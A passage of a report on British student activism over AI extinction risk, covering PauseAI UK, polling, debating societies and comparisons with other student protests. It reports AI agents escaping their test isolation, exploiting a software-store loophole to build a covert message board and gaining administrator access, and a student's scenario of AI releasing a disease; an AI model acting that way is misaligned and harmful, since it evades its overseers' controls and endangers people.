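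One worry about protest is that officials and companies will stop listening to people they associate with it. PauseAI UK has some evidence of this from its fundraising. It acknowledges that some donors want anonymity because they also support think tanks or lobbyists who don't want to be linked with grassroots campaigning. A student hoping for a job at the AI Security Institute or Google DeepMind might reasonably hesitate to join a march past DeepMind's offices, although no British student is known to have lost a job or fellowship place by protesting.

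Protest does not seem to have much reduced campaigners' access to Parliament. While it was organising marches, PauseAI UK also found 63 politicians to sign its letter and several MPs willing to use its notes. ControlAI, which relies on briefings, has about twice as many supporters, but its campaign has probably had more money and staff, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of protesting. Both groups also depend on ordinary people to write to politicians. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, by a volunteer in another country's PauseAI chapter, describes how beginners share sample emails, compare the replies and can take an experienced volunteer to their first meeting. The author works in IT automation and does advocacy despite feeling temperamentally unsuited to it.

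The commenter who asked about the film screening also questioned whether mass protest could bring about a pause. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes a possible future in which protests keep growing, a serious but survivable AI disaster alarms the public, and a march of a million people pushes the prime minister into negotiations. The commenter, who wants the group to receive funding, gave rough probabilities of 50 per cent that the growth continues, 10 per cent that such a disaster happens and 10 per cent that the government responds, which multiply to 0.5 per cent.

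Miller objected that the last two are not independent. A government is much more likely to act after a disaster than before one, so the calculation should use the chance that it responds once the disaster has happened, which he thinks is fairly high. He would also put the chance of the disaster at 0.3. If "fairly high" means 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, or 7.5 per cent, 15 times the commenter's figure. All these inputs are guesses, and neither calculation includes the possibility that the march would happen without PauseAI UK or that the negotiations would fail.

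PauseAI UK concentrates on turning existing concern about AI into political pressure, and relies mostly on other groups and on the progress of AI itself to create that concern. Events in September gave a small indication of how this might work. AI agents and a researcher's resignation alarmed people, and PauseAI UK gave them an organisation to join and a protest to attend within a week. But turnout in November suggests that most of the new supporters have not yet joined a march.

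The group is small enough for individual students to make a noticeable difference. In early 2026 Miller counted about 20 volunteers who gave more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. He hopes to reach 10,000, and put the chance of doing so before AI transforms the world at about 20 per cent with his current staff and 50 per cent with ten employees.

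## How far the concern has spread among students

Most British students have probably heard the warning that AI might kill everyone, which was in the news for much of autumn 2026. Very few have joined a group because of it. Only eight British universities are known to have had a dedicated AI safety group. Even if each group had 200 active members, which is surely too high for the smaller ones, they would total 1,600 of nearly three million students, or about one in 1,800. Other students may share the worry without joining a group, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

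### What students expect from AI

The best recent evidence on student opinion comes from King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), the first round of a survey the university plans to repeat. The polling company Opinium surveyed 1,000 university students in Great Britain between 16 and 29 April 2026 and weighted their answers to match the student population by gender, age and level of course. It also asked 2,000 members of the public many of the same questions.

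Opinium asked respondents which of three statements was closest to their view. Among students, 34 per cent chose the statement that AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest. Another 33 per cent expected it to eliminate jobs too slowly to cause unrest, and 24 per cent thought new jobs would appear fast enough for society to adapt without major disruption.

Among people who gave a view, about 37 per cent of students and 32 per cent of the public expected unrest. The gap is wider when all respondents are counted, because almost a third of the public answered "don't know", compared with a tenth of students. Of all public respondents, 22 per cent chose unrest.

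| View | Students | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI is positive for humanity | 43% | 24% |
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI | 68% | 69% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 55% | 57% |
| AI will create new jobs and opportunities to make up for those lost | 51% | 28% |
| AI will eliminate jobs so fast that it causes civil unrest | 34% | 22% |
| AI will replace more than a quarter of entry-level roles within three years | 62% | 44% |

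Students are as worried about jobs as everyone else, but much more hopeful about AI in general. Men account for much of that hope, with 52 per cent of male students thinking AI is positive for humanity, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of female students. The answers also depend on the wording. While 55 per cent of students said that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates, 51 per cent agreed that it will make up for the jobs lost, so at least one in 20 must have said both. Because opinions are so unsettled, the figure for civil unrest is better read as a sign of widespread unease than as a considered forecast by a third of students.

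### Jobs and extinction are different fears

None of the headline findings in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) concerns extinction. No other published poll of British students seems to have asked about it either, so any figure for the share of students who fear extinction is a guess.

The figures on jobs do not show how many students fear extinction. A student who expects AI to take graduate jobs assumes that it will work well and do what its owners want, whereas one who fears extinction expects the owners to lose control. A student can hold one belief and find the other absurd. The two beliefs also lead to different demands. For example, retraining and a tax on companies that replace workers would help people who lose their jobs, but would not stop a system that nobody could switch off.

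The finding that 43 per cent of students think AI is positive for humanity is slightly more useful, because people who thought AI would probably kill everyone would be unlikely to agree. But someone who put the risk at 5 per cent and expected cures for several diseases might well agree, and that much risk is enough to bring a person to a reading group.

There is also some sympathy for slower development, at least among the general public. King's College London found that two-thirds of people wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. Elena Simperl, who directs the university's AI institute, nevertheless concluded that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". Her reading is defensible, because people can accept a delay for the sake of regulation without wanting one. Still, the finding suggests that many people would be willing to listen to campaigners for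 a pause.

The survey took place before AI agents broke out of their test environments that summer and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. Students' opinions may have changed since. The next round could test this with just two questions, one on how likely students think extinction is and one on whether they have done anything about it.

### A viral video and the student press

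On Saturday 21 November, Daniyaal Anawar, a 20-year-old economics undergraduate at St John's College, Cambridge, posted a video warning of "a decent chance" that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade. The student news site The Tab reported that by Monday the video had more than 1.1 million views on TikTok and 478,000 on Instagram (Cox, 2026, *University of Cambridge student argues 'there's a decent chance that AI kills'*).

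Anawar puts the chance of extinction above 20 per cent. He cites Hinton and Dario Amodei in support, although Hinton's estimate is lower and Amodei's covers more than extinction. In the scenario he describes, AI becomes able to build its own successors without human help, then releases a disease or takes over essentials such as the water supply.

The video also mixes the two fears. In Anawar's other scenario, people survive, but AI does all white-collar work, the companies' owners prosper and almost everybody else joins "a permanent underclass". He gives AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of being able to do all such work by 2028. Many viewers his age may have shared the video because of this scenario, and the view count does not distinguish them from those who feared the first.

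The view count also does not show how many viewers were students or British. Viewing a video takes a moment and does not imply agreement. About 1,000 people went to PauseAI's largest rally, which was held on the day Anawar posted his video. Anawar asked viewers "to learn and spread awareness", and Cox mentions no group or protest for them to join.

The same month, the University of Warwick's student newspaper, The Boar, published a long feature on the danger, *Is AI getting out of control?* (Chua, 2026). It describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, the evaluation group, found that more than 1,200 agents had been involved, 700 of them directly. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they used a loophole in an internal software store to set up a message board. On 6 July OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator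 access to the store, and two days later the agents found another way to reach a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 files and messages.

Chua then covers Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk and the argument over regulation in Washington. The article names no student group or campaign at Warwick, so it is no evidence that its readers were organising. But it treats extinction as important world news, which is good evidence that a student editor thought they would care.

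Other student coverage of AI has dealt with matters closer to student life. *'Expolwed!'*, an opinion piece in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, attacks the Oxford Union for illustrating its programme with AI-generated pictures, one of which contained the nonsense word in the headline. Felix, the Imperial College London student newspaper, reported the college's Machine Learning Society's cheerful view of AI years before the present alarm. In Cambridge, Varsity used the headline *Mohammad Stayyeh, Kunal Shah, and Don McLean to speak at the Union* for its report on a term that also included a debate on AI.

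### Debates and votes

The Oxford Union and the Cambridge Union are debating societies, separate from the students' unions that represent students to their universities. Members vote on a motion after hearing speeches for and against it, so the results can seem like evidence of student opinion.

The Cambridge Union has debated AI several times. Its *Michaelmas Term 2019* (2019) advertised a debate on whether AI would bring more harm than good, with an IBM system arguing alongside the human speakers. On 12 October 2023, the Union debated whether AI is an existential threat. Gorman (2023), in *This House Believes Artificial Intelligence Is An Existential Threat*, spoke for the motion. She founded Aligned AI, a company that tries to make AI act in line with human values.

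By February 2026 the Cambridge Union had moved to a narrower question about medical decisions and autonomous weapons. Its *THB AI Should Be Allowed To Make Decisions About Human Life* lists the Oxford safety researcher Fazl Barez among the speakers against. Four months later he spoke in favour of AI as a "Great Equalizer" at a student-led conference recorded by the Oxford Internet Institute (2026). These positions are consistent, since AI could spread opportunity more evenly and still be unfit to make life-and-death decisions. A vote on one AI motion is therefore a poor guide to opinion on another.

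| Date | Place | Motion or question | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | Cambridge Union | AI is an existential threat | Not known |
| 20 February 2024 | UCL | Is AI an existential threat to humanity? | Not known |
| 25 October 2025 | Oxford Union | ChatGPT is better than your tutor | 17 for, 52 against |
| 19 February 2026 | Cambridge Union | AI should be allowed to make decisions about human life | Not known |
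| 25 June 2026 | Connected Life Summit, Oxford | AI is the Great Equalizer | Not known |

The only known result in the table comes from a freshers' debate about teaching, in which three-quarters of voters preferred their tutors to ChatGPT. The Oxford Blue's *ChatGPT vs your tutor* reported the debate soon after Oxford announced free access to ChatGPT for all its students. It is not known whether the Oxford Union has voted on extinction risk in recent years. Its autumn programme lists Jack Clark, presumably the co-founder of Anthropic, as a guest (Oxford Union, 2026).

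Even if a debating society recorded a vote on extinction, the result might not reflect wider student opinion, because members choose to attend, many have paid a sizeable fee to join, and a witty speaker can win with a weak argument. Scheduling a debate shows only that the organisers expected the subject to draw an audience.

### Compared with Palestine and the youth strike

Other student causes have moved far more people to act. Between 26 April and 30 May 2024, pro-Palestinian protesters set up camps at 36 British higher education institutions, including 21 of the 24 members of the Russell Group of research universities. Freeman, in *'There was nothing to do but take action'*, a Higher Education Policy Institute study, calls this one of the most intensive periods of student protest since the Vietnam War. The first camp was at Warwick, and five camps remained at the end of July.

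No British university is known to have had an encampment, occupation or walkout over the risk of human extinction from AI. The 36 camps outnumber the eight universities with a known AI safety group by more than four to one, and sleeping in a tent for weeks takes much more commitment than attending a reading group.

Freeman interviewed 57 people, including 14 student protesters, and their accounts help to explain the difference. Many students were protesting for the first time, out of anger and a sense of powerlessness. Two separately told him that genocide was "being livestreamed to our phones", and some of the students were Palestinians who felt a duty to their own people. Extinction from AI has not happened, so there are no victims to film, and the Hugging Face attack was alarming to read about but hurt nobody.

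The walkouts of 20 November 2026 are closer in time but less directly comparable. They were part of an International Youth Strike against military spending, held across much of Europe. *University students explain why they joined protests on 20th November* (Cox, 2026) lists the National Union of Students, the Stop the War Coalition and the Young Greens among the British organisers.

Turnout varied widely. Hundreds of students gathered at Bristol, but *More books, less bombs* (Carrillo, 2026) puts the crowd at Imperial at around 22, including staff, although five student societies had organised the event. PauseAI Leicester listed three times that number at its launch. In London, more than 300 people joined the youth strike's main rally in Trafalgar Square, compared with about 1,000 reported at PauseAI's rally the next day.

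The AI campaign can already draw as large a crowd in London as some established student causes. However, its rally was open to everybody, the attendance figure may be the organisers' own, and nobody knows how many of those present were students. The youth strike reached many campuses on the same morning because it could call on existing societies there, a network the AI campaigners lack.

One campaigner at Imperial told Carrillo that it felt harder to mobilise people there than at universities that focus more on the humanities. If that impression is right, it matters for AI activism, because the safety groups recruit heavily among scientists and engineers.

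### Why AI groups ask little of their universities

Camping on campus made sense for the protesters of 2024 because university leaders could grant their demands. The protesters asked universities to disclose and sell investments linked to the war, cut research ties, fund scholarships for Palestinians and protect the right to protest. After talks with protesters, the University of Reading agreed to sell its holdings in Barclays. In November 2026, a student at Birmingham also wanted their university to leave the Defence University Alliance, a government scheme to increase defence research and steer students towards careers in the sector.

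Universities cannot pause frontier AI, because companies build the most capable models, mostly in the United States, and only governments could make them all stop. Students who want a pause therefore march past company offices or write to MPs. Those who prefer research borrow the university's rooms, recruit its students and hope to work with its academics, so they have little reason to confront it.

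This does not fully explain why the AI groups make so few demands. Reading's decision can hardly have affected Barclays, but campaigners still thought it worth winning because it put a respectable institution on their side. AI groups could seek similar victories by asking a university to turn away the leading developers from its careers fair or to stop buying their products. Many members probably think such gestures would achieve too little to be worth the effort, and some hope to work for those developers.

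No students' union is known to have passed a motion on extinction risk from AI, though unions do not always publish their motions, so one may exist. The closest known example is a motion titled "Opposition to Unethical Uses of AI", in Oxford SU's *CCR TT Week 3 2026 Motions* (2026). It would instruct the union's full-time elected officers to press the university to require that all its AI suppliers forbid military and surveillance use of their products. Public sources do not make clear whether it passed.

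The Oxford motion is closer to the youth strike than to the AI safety groups, because it is about what people do with AI rather than AI that escapes their control. Its method would work for either concern. Charity law makes it awkward for a union to campaign for a global treaty, and Freeman found that such restrictions made the Palestine protesters lose trust in some unions. A union takes much less risk when it campaigns about what its university buys for its own students. For instance, it could ask the university to buy AI only from companies that let outside evaluators test their models before release.
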